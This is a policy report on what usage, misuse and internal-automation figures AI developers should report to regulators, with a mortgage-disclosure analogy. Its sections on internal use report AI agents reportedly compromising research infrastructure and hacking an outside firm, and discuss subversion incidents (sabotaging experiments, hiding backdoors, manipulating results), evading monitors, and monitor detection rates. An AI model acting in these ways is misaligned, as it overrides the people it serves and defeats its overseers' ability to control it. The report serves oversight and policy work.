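Another objection to sorting conversations by purpose is political. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, and they mention the option of restricting usage monitoring to high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents. Companies can partly meet this objection by reporting totals without handing over any text. The restriction would miss some of the most worrying conversations, such as those about suicide on ordinary consumer accounts.

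### Work that agents do

Because an agent takes many steps to finish one task, the share of work that agents do depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a company's staff use a model like this in one month:

| | Tasks | Requests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a chat window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Agent runs | 20 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| Agents' share | 2% | 67% | 91% |

All three percentages are correct, so a developer that could choose the unit could make its customers look cautious or adventurous. Tokens are probably the best choice because providers already count them in the same way for both kinds of work. But a high share of tokens does not mean that the work is unsupervised, because an engineer may be checking every step the agent takes.

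The length of unattended runs comes closer to what an oversight body wants to know. A run would last from a person's last instruction until the next one, or until the agent finished. Developers should report the longest 1 per cent of runs as well as the median, because an average would hide the few very long ones. They should also report the number of steps, since an agent that spends five of its six hours waiting for a slow test has done less unsupervised work than one that was busy throughout. The measure would still miss careless supervision, because a user who clicks "approve" every two minutes without reading anything would produce a series of short runs that look well supervised.

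A developer can measure these runs in its own app, where it sees each click. When a customer has built the application, the developer receives requests but may not know which came from a person and which from the customer's software. Stein and colleagues propose measuring how much applications use tools such as web browsers. Tool use is easier to detect, but it is a better indication of what an agent could do than of how long it works alone, and a raw count would give using a calculator the same weight as making a bank transfer.

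### Safeguard flags and the violations they miss

The number of safeguard flags depends on how a company sets up its filters, so it is not a direct measure of misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run at the same time, each of which detects a particular type of harm. If one message triggers three of them, the company could report one flag or three. Counting requests with at least one flag solves that problem, but a user who rewords the same forbidden question ten times would still add ten to the count.

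The larger difficulty is that companies differ in how many violations they catch. Two figures describe a filter's quality. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that it flags. Consider two firms in the same quarter:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Precision | 40% | 80% |
| Correct flags | 80,000 | 16,000 |
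| Recall | 50% | 10% |
| Real violations | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Violations missed | 80,000 | 144,000 |
| Wrong flags | 120,000 | 4,000 |

The number of real violations comes from a simple formula:

real violations = flags × precision ÷ recall

The firms have the same amount of misuse. A regulator that saw only the flags would conclude that Firm A had ten times as much, and would send its inspectors there, even though Firm A was looking harder for misuse. Knowing each firm's precision as well would not correct the mistake, because Firm A would still have five times as many correct flags. The regulator would need recall to see that Firm B misses nine violations out of ten. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse may give companies a reason to detect less of it.

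The Digital Services Act offers a precedent for asking about the quality of detection. According to the European Commission, it requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated content moderation. A single accuracy figure would be misleading here because nearly all requests are harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would still score 99.84 per cent. If each firm handled 100 million requests, Firm A's filter would classify about 99.80 per cent of them correctly and Firm B's about 99.85 per cent, even though Firm B's misses most violations. The return should therefore ask for precision and recall separately.

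Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because staff can review a sample of flags. To estimate recall, they have to look for violations among the requests that the filter let through. If they read a random 10,000 of these, they would expect to find about 8 violations at Firm A and 14 at Firm B. With so few violations, they could only estimate that recall was roughly 34 to 70 per cent at Firm A and 6 to 17 per cent at Firm B. That would be enough to tell the firms apart, but not to see whether Firm B had improved from 10 to 12 per cent.

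Random samples will not work for the rarest and most dangerous requests. If one request in ten million seeks help with a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. The company could instead send test requests to its own filter and count how many the filter catches. This would measure recall only for the tricks the testers had thought of, so the company should state in its return which method it used to produce the figure.

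Firm A has better recall, but it also wrongly flags 120,000 requests. If it blocks them all, many nurses, novelists and security researchers will not get an answer. That may be acceptable for weapons, but Firm B's settings might be preferable for mild abuse. Firms would therefore need to report flags, precision and recall separately for each type of harm.

### Banned accounts and incident rates

Anthropic has published the number of accounts it banned in each of four consecutive half-years. The figures first appeared in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 editions.

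| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period. Anthropic may have had more abusive users, better detection, stricter rules or a wave of fake accounts that one person created in bulk. The company doesn't report how many accounts are in use or why it banned these ones, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. A change in the stated grounds for a ban does not explain the increase. The January 2026 edition added breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and of its policy on supported regions, and the July edition, which reports the increase,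 uses the same wording.

The appeals are the only evidence about wrongful bans, and they allow only a wide range of estimates. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone it banned, the number would be about 1.2 million. They probably weren't, since a spammer with 5,000 accounts has little reason to contest each ban. Reviewing a few thousand randomly chosen bans would narrow the range considerably.

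Anthropic's child-safety figures show how changes in units and methods can make a company's numbers hard to compare over time. The company reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026 it gave 15,079 "reports" rather than pieces of content, and the three categories it listed add up to only 14,825. Its detection methods also changed. In the first half of 2025 it described matching uploads against known images. It later added classifiers that look for new images, and these produced 2,018 of the 2026 reports. Part of the increase therefore came from better detection, although the total alone could suggest that the problem had grown worse.

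An authority would probably base few, if any, decisions on the number of bans alone. It is more useful to report how the company responds to confirmed violations, for example the share of accounts with a serious violation that it closed within a week. If an authority still wants the total number of bans, it should also ask for the reasons, the number of active accounts and the error rate in a random sample of bans.

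An incident rate is more useful, but it requires a firm definition of "task". Suppose customers complete a million tasks with an agent, each task takes 50 requests, and 30 tasks end in an incident. The developer can report 30 incidents per million tasks or 0.6 per million requests. The task is the better unit because it is what the customer wanted done, though the developer may have to infer from its records where one task ends and the next begins.

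A developer that never looked for incidents could report an incident rate of zero, so developers should also report a measure of how well they detect incidents. One easy measure is the share of incidents that the developer found itself rather than learned of from customers, journalists or researchers. If outsiders found nine out of ten, the developer's own monitoring is probably missing many more.

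Counts of flags and bans, and any breakdown by purpose, also need an estimate of recall, because each depends on a judgment about what a request or an account was doing. Token totals and run lengths in a developer's own app come directly from its records, so they need only consistent definitions.

### How much companies publish already

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of voluntary disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Several of these questions overlap with the draft return. They cover the amount of usage, its distribution by country, the split between consumers and businesses, monthly users of the company's main products, the five largest government contracts, and statistics on how the company enforces its rules.

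The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Usage data and economic impact were among the topics companies disclosed least about. The fall in the score overstates the decline in openness because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so only 9 of the 100 stayed the same. But some companies withdrew information they had previously published, and only 7 agreed to submit their own reports, down from 14 a year earlier.

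IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can answer nearly all the questions. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and the developers of the best-known models scored much lower. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. If they are right, publicity alone will not get developers to publish the missing usage figures.

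Companies also publish accounts of misuse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists three OpenAI reports on malicious use from 2025 and two from Anthropic. In its reports, OpenAI names hacking groups and propaganda campaigns, describes their methods and gives the number of accounts it closed. This information is valuable to people who defend computer networks. But OpenAI decides which cases to describe, so an increase from one report to the next may reflect its choice of cases rather than a rise in misuse. The institute found no comparable reports on frontier models from Meta or xAI.

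A more recent review, summarised in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), found that a few leading companies are working out what to share while the rest are slow to follow. The review also found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common the harms are. This is roughly what we would expect from voluntary disclosure, since a company can advertise its popularity but gains little by publishing its failure rate.

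### Models that run on other companies' servers

All of these figures are easiest to collect when the developer runs the model itself. Ansari notes that when Amazon's cloud service hosts the model instead, Amazon passes on the developer's token accounting and keeps its own billing data, so volume is still available. However, the developer may know little about the host's customers, their industries or their unattended runs. If both companies reported the same requests, the regulator would count them twice. The simplest rule would require whoever runs the model to report its use and name the model, but the three state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so they would not cover a host that trains none.

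Use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is even harder to measure. Stein and colleagues point out that many users of these models rent servers from a cloud company, which could report at least the volume of use. Others run the models on their own machines, and no one could realistically collect reports from thousands of small operators. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may serve a million people and another may never be run. There may also be no safeguard flags or bans to count, since a person who runs a model at home can leave out the filter and has no account to ban. A developer could therefore truthfully report zero flags for its open-weight model even if the model were widely misused.

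In their transparency index, Wan and colleagues give a company credit if it states that it lacks a figure and names the party that holds it. A legal duty could work the same way. A developer that could not report how hospitals use its model would have to list the cloud companies that host the model under contract, so the authority would know where to send its next request.

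## Which numbers about a developer's own use should be reported?

A developer employs the people who use its models internally and keeps the logs, so it does not depend on customers or cloud companies for data on that use. Its figures on internal use could therefore be more complete than its figures on customers' use. Deciding what to count is harder than collecting the data, because an authority would most like to know how far AI systems have taken over the work of building AI, and that work has no obvious unit of measurement.

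### Why internal use matters

Developers use their models to write training code, run experiments and generate data that later models learn from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). A mistake in that code can pass into the next model. The company may never notice the mistake, and if it does, fixing it is expensive because the company has to train the model again.

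Models that do this work also have access that no customer has. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a model with unintended goals, or one compromised by an attacker, could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison its successor's training data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that internal agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models had also hacked the start-up Hugging Face.

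Outsiders usually learn late about models that developers use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Alan Chan and four colleagues published in March 2026, describes the main concern as an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes to a company's training code each week and its engineers can check 300 of them properly. If the agents submit 3,000 a week the next quarter and the engineers can still check only 300, the number of unchecked changes rises from 700 to 2,700 a week. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

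Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. An authority would therefore need figures on how much work AI does and how well people or other systems check it.

### The 14 metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks; the same scores compared with those of people and of mixed teams; share of staged sabotage that the company's monitors catch; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
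| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight; AI subversion incidents |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; distribution of computing power; computing as a share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

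The experimental metrics mostly measure what a model can do in a test, so they are not deployment metrics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

Some of the metrics based on real work are easy to collect but unreliable. A company can ask its staff how much faster AI makes them, and Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic has reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. A company can also count its researchers, but the number is hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable until automation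 is complete, so a company could hire more researchers while its agents took over more of the work.

Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments, and rate each by how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the information would be for the company.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
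| AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |

### AI use in high-stakes decisions

High-stakes decisions include launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams and releasing a model. After each one, the staff responsible would complete a short survey on whether AI had proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI system was and describe how they had overseen it. A company might then report that staff had adopted AI recommendations largely unchanged in 5 of the quarter's 14 major decisions.

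A company could add these questions to the form that managers already sign before a training run. Chan and colleagues list the metric in their summary among the most feasible starting points for companies, but their detailed assessment rates its feasibility as low to moderate, because each company would have to define which decisions count and how to judge the AI system's part in them. The answers would be highly sensitive, since they could reveal a company's strategy.

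The metric's main weakness is that it depends on judgement. Suppose a research director asks a model to rank three experiments, thinks for ten minutes and approves the top one. She could honestly answer either that AI supplied analysis or that she adopted its recommendation. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and add that the metric does not show whether the decisions were good. The numbers would also be small enough that one answer could noticeably change the percentage. With 14 decisions in a quarter, it would change by seven points, so a return should give the counts as well.

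### Subversion incidents

In a subversion incident, an AI system tries to undermine real research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The company would record what the system attempted, on which task, how staff found out, how severe the damage was or could have been, and whether the behaviour looked deliberate. It would then report the number of incidents and their severity.

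Counting these incidents requires a monitoring system, which can take a lot of engineering work and computing power. Some developers now have one. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed finished work, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to people.

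The monitor blocked more than 21,000 actions during the month, and people received about 220 transcripts. The number of real subversion attempts may have been much smaller than either figure, because an agent can also do something dangerous through incompetence or because its instructions were unclear. If one company reported blocked actions and another reported only confirmed sabotage, the first could look a thousand times worse even if their agents behaved the same way.

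Undercounting is more worrying than overcounting, because a system that is trying to subvert research may also try to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the monitors are good.

One useful measure in Chan and colleagues' experimental group is the share of staged sabotage that a company's monitors catch. A return should give this detection rate beside the count of incidents, just as it should give recall beside safeguard flags. The rate may overstate how well the monitors work, because in the staged tests the company tells the model to misbehave, and a model that hid its intentions unprompted might be harder to catch.

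### Distribution of computing power

This metric shows how a developer splits its computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers. Inference means running a finished model, so internal inference includes running the agents that write the developer's research code. If internal inference grew much faster than inference for customers, the developer would probably be automating more of its research. If both grew, the developer might only be getting bigger.

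Developers already track computing power closely to control costs and plan training runs, so the raw data exist. But companies categorize its use differently, and the internal share can change for reasons unrelated to automation. For example, a sudden rise in customer demand would reduce that share even if every agent in the research department kept working. The figures are also highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and priorities. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

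A breakdown can reveal changes that a total hides, as in an example from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power it allocated to one type of training fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 per cent for others. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by about 2 per cent. An authority that received only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction, but it might have thought that research had slowed sharply if it had received only the Astra figure.

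The share of computing spent on safety depends on the denominator. Anthropic spent about 6 per cent of its AI research computing on safety work in one week of July, and about 12 per cent within the part of the research that AI drove, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary combined these figures into a range of 6 to 12 per cent, although they are shares of different totals. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. The share also depends on what counts as safety work, since a test of whether a new model can hack into a bank might be either safety work or ordinary evaluation. A company that wanted to look more careful could classify such tests as safety work.

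### The capital share

The capital share is the simplest of the four metrics:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

A developer that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 75 per cent. If agents take over work that people used to do, the company will probably spend more on computing and less on salaries, so the share should rise. But it can also rise for other reasons:

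| | Computing | Other spending | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 billion | $1 billion | 75% |
| Agents costing $250 million replace staff costing $250 million | $3.25 billion | $0.75 billion | 81% |
| The price of computing rises by a third | $4 billion | $1 billion | 80% |
| The company pays for a larger training run | $5 billion | $1 billion | 83% |

Only the second row involves more automation, but the capital share rises almost as much when computing becomes more expensive, and more when the company trains a larger model. The share can also fall despite more automation. If the price of computing fell by a third after the agents replaced the staff, the company would spend about $2.17 billion on computing and its capital share would be 74 per cent, slightly below the starting point.

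Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest combining the metric with the distribution of computing power. If most of the extra spending went to internal inference, automation would be the more likely explanation, whereas a larger training run would appear under training. But an authority that already had the full distribution would learn little more from the capital share. The main advantage of the capital share is that an auditor could compare it with the research accounts companies already keep for budgets and tax.

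### A shorter list with fewer numbers

Charnock and colleagues start from what a developer should disclose about its internal models, and their list contains more description than measurement:

| Category | Descriptions | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ | Scores on research benchmarks; share of internal inference that internally deployed models perform |
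| Usage | Kinds of task; methods of review | Typical time without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and controls, and how staff have tried to defeat them | Scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; planned responses to bad behaviour; how often policies change | Approximate number of employees with access |

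Charnock and colleagues define an internal model as any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, model evaluation or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can use it too. Earlier papers covered models that only the developer could use. The newer definition is useful for any reporting rule because, under the older one, a developer could stop reporting a model's internal use on the day the model went on sale, even though the same agents would still be doing the same work.

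They recognise that companies may resist the full list, so they give priority to four items that they think offer a large benefit at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safety measures apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods

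Only the last item includes a number, and it needs a careful definition. Suppose agents make 900 one-line edits that nobody reads, and engineers check 100 major changes. The company has reviewed 10 per cent of its changes, but perhaps all of the important ones. It would be better to report major and minor changes separately, with a common rule for telling them apart.

How useful the figure is also depends on what counts as "review". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors ask staff to explain selected pieces of work without help from AI. The share of staff who passed could become a metric, though collecting it would take far more work than counting approvals.

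### Where the two papers differ

The two papers agree that outsiders need to know more about autonomy, oversight and computing power, but they would ask governments to collect different things first. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of computing power among their four candidates. Charnock and colleagues include a narrower version in their full list but not in their priorities, and they include the capital share in neither. Charnock and colleagues also discuss the value of disclosing recent incidents, but their priority item covers what a company monitors and how it would respond, so a company could answer it without reporting the number of incidents.

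Charnock and colleagues make human review a priority, but Chan and colleagues do not include their closest metric among their four for governments. That metric records defects in AI-generated work according to how much oversight the work received. It would be more informative than Charnock and colleagues' metric because it could show whether review catches mistakes, but Chan and colleagues say it requires the most effort of their oversight metrics.

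Much of the difference comes from the criteria. Charnock and colleagues chose items that companies could disclose with little downside, while Chan and colleagues chose theirs for confidential reporting, where sensitivity matters less. For an authority with the power to keep reports confidential, the strongest combination is probably the distribution of computing power, the share of major changes that experts review, and subversion incidents with a detection rate. A change in any of these could justify a specific response, such as an inspection or a demand for more reviewers. It is harder to name a decision that a rise in the capital share would justify.

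### Every 90 days, or sooner

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce than a trigger, but it can delay reports of important changes that happen mid-quarter. The trigger has the same weakness as the EU code's updates, because the developer judges what matters. Charnock and colleagues are not very worried about this, since they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead.

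The proposal leaves the definition of "significant change" for later work. Under one possible test it describes, a developer would update its report when something invalidated its existing safety case, the written argument that its use of the model is safe. If little had changed, the quarterly report could mostly confirm the previous one. New kinds of privileged work would require a report in any case. The proposal acknowledges that frequent triggers might lead companies to rush their reports.

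Recent figures suggest that reporting every 90 days is not too often. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as long. An annual report could have missed the whole change. However, the two parts of the proposal should stay separate for numbers. If a developer sent totals after 37 days because it had introduced a new model, an analyst could not easily compare them with 90-day totals. Developers could instead explain a change when it happens and report figures only for fixed quarters.

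### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies published figures on the automation of their own research in September 2026. The two headline figures measure different things:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development |
| What it measures | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days | Level of automation in different kinds of work |
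| Denominator | Working time of the whole research organisation | The AI research work that Anthropic measured |
| Date | Mid-August 2026 | August 2026 |

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reaching this milestone does not show how much of the company's research the system does. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

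OpenAI's other measures are also hard to interpret. Its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If OpenAI halved its prices, both figures would halve without any change in the work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

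Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, while more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work had reached AL5.

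*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

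The result depends heavily on how that model distinguishes "collaborates" from "leads". At least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3, just below the line. If a different rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26 to about 32 per cent without any change in how people at Anthropic work. People could rate a random sample of the same tasks to test for such errors. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics, according to Raj.

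OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable, because agents' share of working time can differ widely from the share of tasks they lead. For example, if agents spend 300 hours watching one training run while staff spend 100 hours designing 30 experiments, the agents work three times as long as the staff but lead only one of the 31 tasks. So although OpenAI's 3.1 agent days for every human day would put agents at about 76 per cent of all working time, that does not make its figure three times Anthropic's 26 per cent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

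OpenAI has already taken a step towards comparable figures by sorting its agents' work with another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. A regulator could require every developer to report running time and level of automation for each phase. It would also need to specify who rates the tasks and how much a ten-minute task should count relative to one that takes a month.

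### When would a figure require action?

Bodkin and colleagues object that neither company has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits. They make the same criticism of Chan and colleagues' metrics, asking what value would indicate excessive risk. Nobody has a good answer yet. There is no evidence, for example, that research becomes dangerous at 50 per cent on Anthropic's index and not at 40, even though a 50 per cent threshold would be easy to write into a rule.

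Chan and colleagues also concede that many of their metrics describe automation that has already happened, and that the last steps to be automated may matter most. A metric based on total output could miss those steps. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of the text that its research agents produce. If agents took over the planning as well, the total amount of text would barely change, but people would have given up one of the main ways they control the research. Breaking the total down by research phase would at least make the change visible.

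A regulator could start with a weaker threshold that requires only an explanation. For example, a developer might have to explain any quarter in which the share of major changes reviewed by experts fell by more than ten percentage points. The regulator could then decide whether the remaining safeguards were adequate, without first knowing exactly when automation becomes unsafe.

### Could publication start a race?

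Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing computing shares could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power into internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own.

They reply that developers can publish general summaries and send sensitive details to regulators, or to outside evaluators under non-disclosure agreements. Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals, which would show that internal use had risen without naming the company responsible. Confidential reporting answers most of the objection, because rivals would not see the figures and so could not react to them. The objection also applies much less to figures on human review or safety measures, which reveal little about how fast a company is advancing.

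Secrecy also has drawbacks. A developer that knows nothing about its rivals may overestimate their progress and race anyway. Voters and independent researchers would have to trust the authority to respond well to figures they could not see. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, so at least one leading developer does not regard all publication as too dangerous.

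An authority could publish each company's levels of automation and human review while keeping the computing power figures confidential. If those figures showed several developers moving computing power into internal research in the same quarter, the authority could discuss the change with all of them before any had to guess what the others were doing.

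## How does consumer finance law define what lenders must report?

AI developers have no agreed definitions of "task", "review" or "significant change", so each company's figures depend on the definitions it chooses. American mortgage lenders have much less freedom to choose their own definitions. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975, they file a loan/application register, a table with one row for each application. A federal rule called Regulation C defines the columns. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of financial firms, writes the rule and runs the website where lenders file.

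eCFR's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* currently gives the data three purposes: to help the public judge whether lenders serve the housing needs of their communities, to help officials decide where to direct public investment, and to help identify possible discrimination. Most columns clearly relate to at least one of these. For example, a city can use the property's location to see which neighbourhoods get few loans.

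### Who files, and what counts as an application

Regulation C mainly uses numerical thresholds to determine which lenders must report. A bank or credit union must report its 2026 mortgages if it had an office in a metropolitan area, made at least 25 mortgages in each of the two previous years, had more than $59 million in assets at the end of 2025, and met a few smaller conditions. The CFPB adjusts the asset threshold for inflation every year. A bank that made 40 mortgages in 2024 and 24 in 2025 does not have to report its 2026 mortgages. Other lenders face the same location and volume tests but no asset test. For lines of credit secured on a home, the volume threshold is 200 a year.

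A lender can determine on 1 January whether it must report, using figures it already has, but a developer covered by the state AI laws must decide for itself when it has begun to use a model "extensively".

An application is an oral or written request for a loan that follows the lender's own procedures for that type of credit. Someone who calls to ask about interest rates has usually not applied. What counts as an application can vary by lender, since one bank may take applications by phone while another requires a form.

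The register includes applications that the lender refused or that the customer withdrew or never completed, as well as approved loans that the customer did not take. Without these rows, a bank that made 50 loans to Black borrowers would look the same whether 60 or 500 had applied. These rows provide the kind of denominator that most AI incident reports lack.

### How the register grew

After the financial crisis, Congress required more detailed data in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The CFPB implemented this with a 2015 rule, most of which applied from January 2018. The new data included credit scores and debt-to-income ratios, according to *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2021), a study by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Lenders also had to give more detail on price, race and ethnicity, and many had to report home-secured lines of credit for the first time. The largest lenders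 have filed quarterly as well as annually since 2020.

The new columns made the old ones easier to interpret. Suppose two people with the same income apply for the same loan, and the bank approves the one with a credit score of 760 but refuses the one with a score of 560. Before 2018, the register did not include credit scores, so this ordinary decision might have looked like discrimination. An analyst can now compare applicants with similar scores.

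At the same time, the CFPB exempted some small lenders by raising the reporting threshold for banks from one mortgage a year to 25. The exemption seems to have removed little information from the data. According to the CFPB's *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023), the share of ordinary first mortgages covered fell from 97.0 per cent in early 2017 to 93.8 per cent a year later, while coverage of lines of credit rose from almost nothing to about 80 per cent.

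### One application, column by column

Suppose Elena Ruiz applies to a bank in Fresno on 3 March 2026 for $310,000 to buy a house. The bank offers her $280,000 and she accepts. Her row would include these entries:

| Column | Entry | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Loan identifier | A string of letters and digits | Starts with the bank's own code, ends with two check digits, and must not contain her name or date of birth |
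| Application date | 3 March 2026 | The day the bank received it, or the date on the form |
| Action taken | 1 | Code for a loan that the bank made |
| Loan amount | $280,000 | The amount granted |
| Income | 85 | $84,600, rounded to the nearest thousand |
| Property location | Address, county, census tract | A tract is a small area that the census uses |
| Ethnicity | 1 and 11 | Codes for "Hispanic or Latino" and "Mexican" |
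| Rate spread | 0.45 | Her yearly cost of 6.85 per cent, minus a market benchmark of 6.40 |

The rules specify how the bank must fill in each entry. It reports only the income it relied on, in thousands of dollars, so if it counted an applicant's $85,000 but ignored her husband's $40,000, the entry is 85. If she declines to state her ethnicity at a branch, the bank records its own judgement based on her appearance or surname, and notes in another column that it did so. The public version of the file leaves out her street address.

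The amount is less simple than it looks, because three different figures could describe one application: what she asked for, what the bank approved and what she borrowed. Utah's Credit Unions' *Data Collection Guide* (2023), a handbook for local lenders, lists which one to use. Applied to this case, with the official action codes, the answers are:

| What happens | Action code | Amount |
|---|---|---|
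| She accepts the offer of $280,000 | 1, loan made | $280,000 |
| She turns that offer down | 3, denied | $310,000 |
| The bank approves $310,000 but she borrows elsewhere | 2, approved but not accepted | $310,000 |
| She withdraws before the bank decides | 4, withdrawn | $310,000 |

The bank must record a refusal even though it offered her $280,000, because it refused the loan she asked for. If lenders could choose, one might well record such a case as an approval, which would make its refusal rate look lower. Requiring every lender to record these cases in the same way prevents this.

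Mortgages often pass through several companies, as AI models do. The official interpretations in the CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* assign the duty to report each loan to the institution that made the credit decision. If a small lender forwards an application to a large one, which approves it and buys the loan after closing, the large lender reports it even though the small lender's name is on the contract. A lender that follows the criteria of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages, still reports the decision, because Fannie Mae did not review the application.

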